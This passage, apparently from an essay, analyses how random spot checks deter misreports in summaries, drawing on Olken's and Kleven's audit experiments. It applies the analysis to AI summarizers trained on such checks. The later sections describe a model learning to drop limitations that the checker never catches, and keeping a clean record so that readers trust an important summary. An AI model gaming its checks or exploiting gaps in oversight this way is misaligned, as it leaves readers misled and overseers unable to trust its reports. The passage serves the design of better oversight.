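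The summarizer must also believe that the check will happen. If the threat of a check keeps the summarizer accurate, the checker expects every table to be accurate and has little reason to confirm it. Carroll and Egorov note that if verifying takes even a little time or effort, the checker has no incentive to check a report they already believe. An editor or an AI developer can solve this by routinely checking a fixed number of rows for each summary. A single reader who merely intends to check will probably stop after a few clean results.

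### Many summaries from the same source

A summarizer who misreports repeatedly is much easier to catch than one who does it once. If 20 summaries each contain one misreport and a checker opens five of 40 rows in each, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.875^20, or 93%. On average, the first catch comes in the eighth summary. The summarizer can then be penalized by losing future readers' trust, provided it cares about those readers and they hear about the catch.

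The checker can also concentrate the same 100 checks on five randomly chosen summaries, opening 20 rows in each. This gives a 97% chance of catching at least one misreport, slightly more than spreading the checks out. Each misreport still has a 12.5% chance of discovery as long as the summarizer doesn't know which summaries the checker will choose, so the deterrent effect is the same if the penalty applies to each misreport. A person may also find it easier to read 20 papers on one treatment than five on each of four.

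Banning a summarizer after its first error would be a poor policy, however, because honest writers make errors too. At the 8% rate of serious errors that Baethge and Jergas found in medical articles, 100 checked rows would contain about eight. A summarizer who added one deliberate misreport to each 40-row table would raise the expected number to 10.5. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. An 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would require about 800 checked rows.

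A checker can deter deliberate errors without knowing which errors were deliberate. A fixed penalty for every error gives the summarizer the same reason not to add another, however many honest errors the table already contains. It also gives careless summarizers a reason to read more closely. But it penalizes honest summarizers for ordinary mistakes, and they may respond by refusing difficult topics or leaving out papers that are easy to misread.

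### Evidence from real audits

Field experiments suggest that people respond to the threat of a check, though not always as the auditor hoped. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Olken measured missing spending by comparing what each village reported spending with engineers' independent estimates of what the road should have cost. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but most of it continued. Villages facing an audit also gave more project jobs to relatives of local officials, which auditors would have found harder to fault.

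In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven and colleagues describe an experiment with over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. They randomly chose whom to audit, and the next year randomly chose who would get letters threatening an audit. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither changed how much people declared of the income that employers or banks also reported to the tax authority, where there was already almost no evasion.

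This fits the earlier suggestion to divide the checking of references between software and random checks. If software already confirms that all 40 papers exist, the threat of a random check does little more to prevent invented references. It should matter more for claims about what each paper found, where the summarizer's account is the only record. But the taxpayers and village officials faced fines or public embarrassment, and neither experiment shows how a reviewer or a language model would respond to a spot check of a summary.

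### Where deterrence fails

Deterrence works poorly when a single summary matters a great deal. Suppose a company expects approval of its drug to be worth 100 times what it would lose if a checker exposed a misreport. To deter the company from misreporting, the chance of discovery must then exceed 99%. If one row in 40 is false, the checker must read all 40 papers, because reading 39 leaves a 2.5% chance of missing it. A good record on 20 minor summaries offers little protection, since the summarizer may have kept it clean so that readers would trust the important one.

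Deterrence also fails when the penalty is too weak. If L is zero, the condition requires a chance of discovery above 100%, which no check can provide, so the summarizer always tries, like Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker. Many AI summaries may be close to this case. A reader who finds a wrong row can ask for a new summary or switch to another tool, but neither response penalizes the model during that conversation. A penalty can affect the model's behaviour only through its developer, for example if the developer uses failed checks in training.

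Training can apply the deterrence condition even if the model has no information about probabilities. If a kind of misreport earns a negative reward on average, training will tend to make it rarer, but this happens separately for each kind. Suppose an uncaught misreport earns a reward of b and a caught one earns −10b. If the checker catches 12.5% of wrong verdicts, each wrong verdict earns an average of 0.875b − 1.25b = −0.375b. If the checker never catches dropped limitations, each one still earns b.

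Training a summarizer on this check would reduce wrong verdicts but encourage it to leave out limitations. The measured error rate could fall to zero without the summaries becoming more reliable, much as the villages had less missing money but gave more jobs to relatives. The programs that Wen and colleagues trained on easy tests improved in a similarly narrow way.

A developer can counter this by sometimes having an expert read the whole paper and look for anything the row left out. These checks can be rare if the penalty is large. If an expert checks a random 2% of rows and always recognizes a dropped limitation, a penalty of more than 49 times the gain makes the omission unprofitable. At 40 rows per summary, the expert would read about 16 papers for every 20 summaries. This method can't deter the kinds of error that even the expert would miss, however large the penalty.
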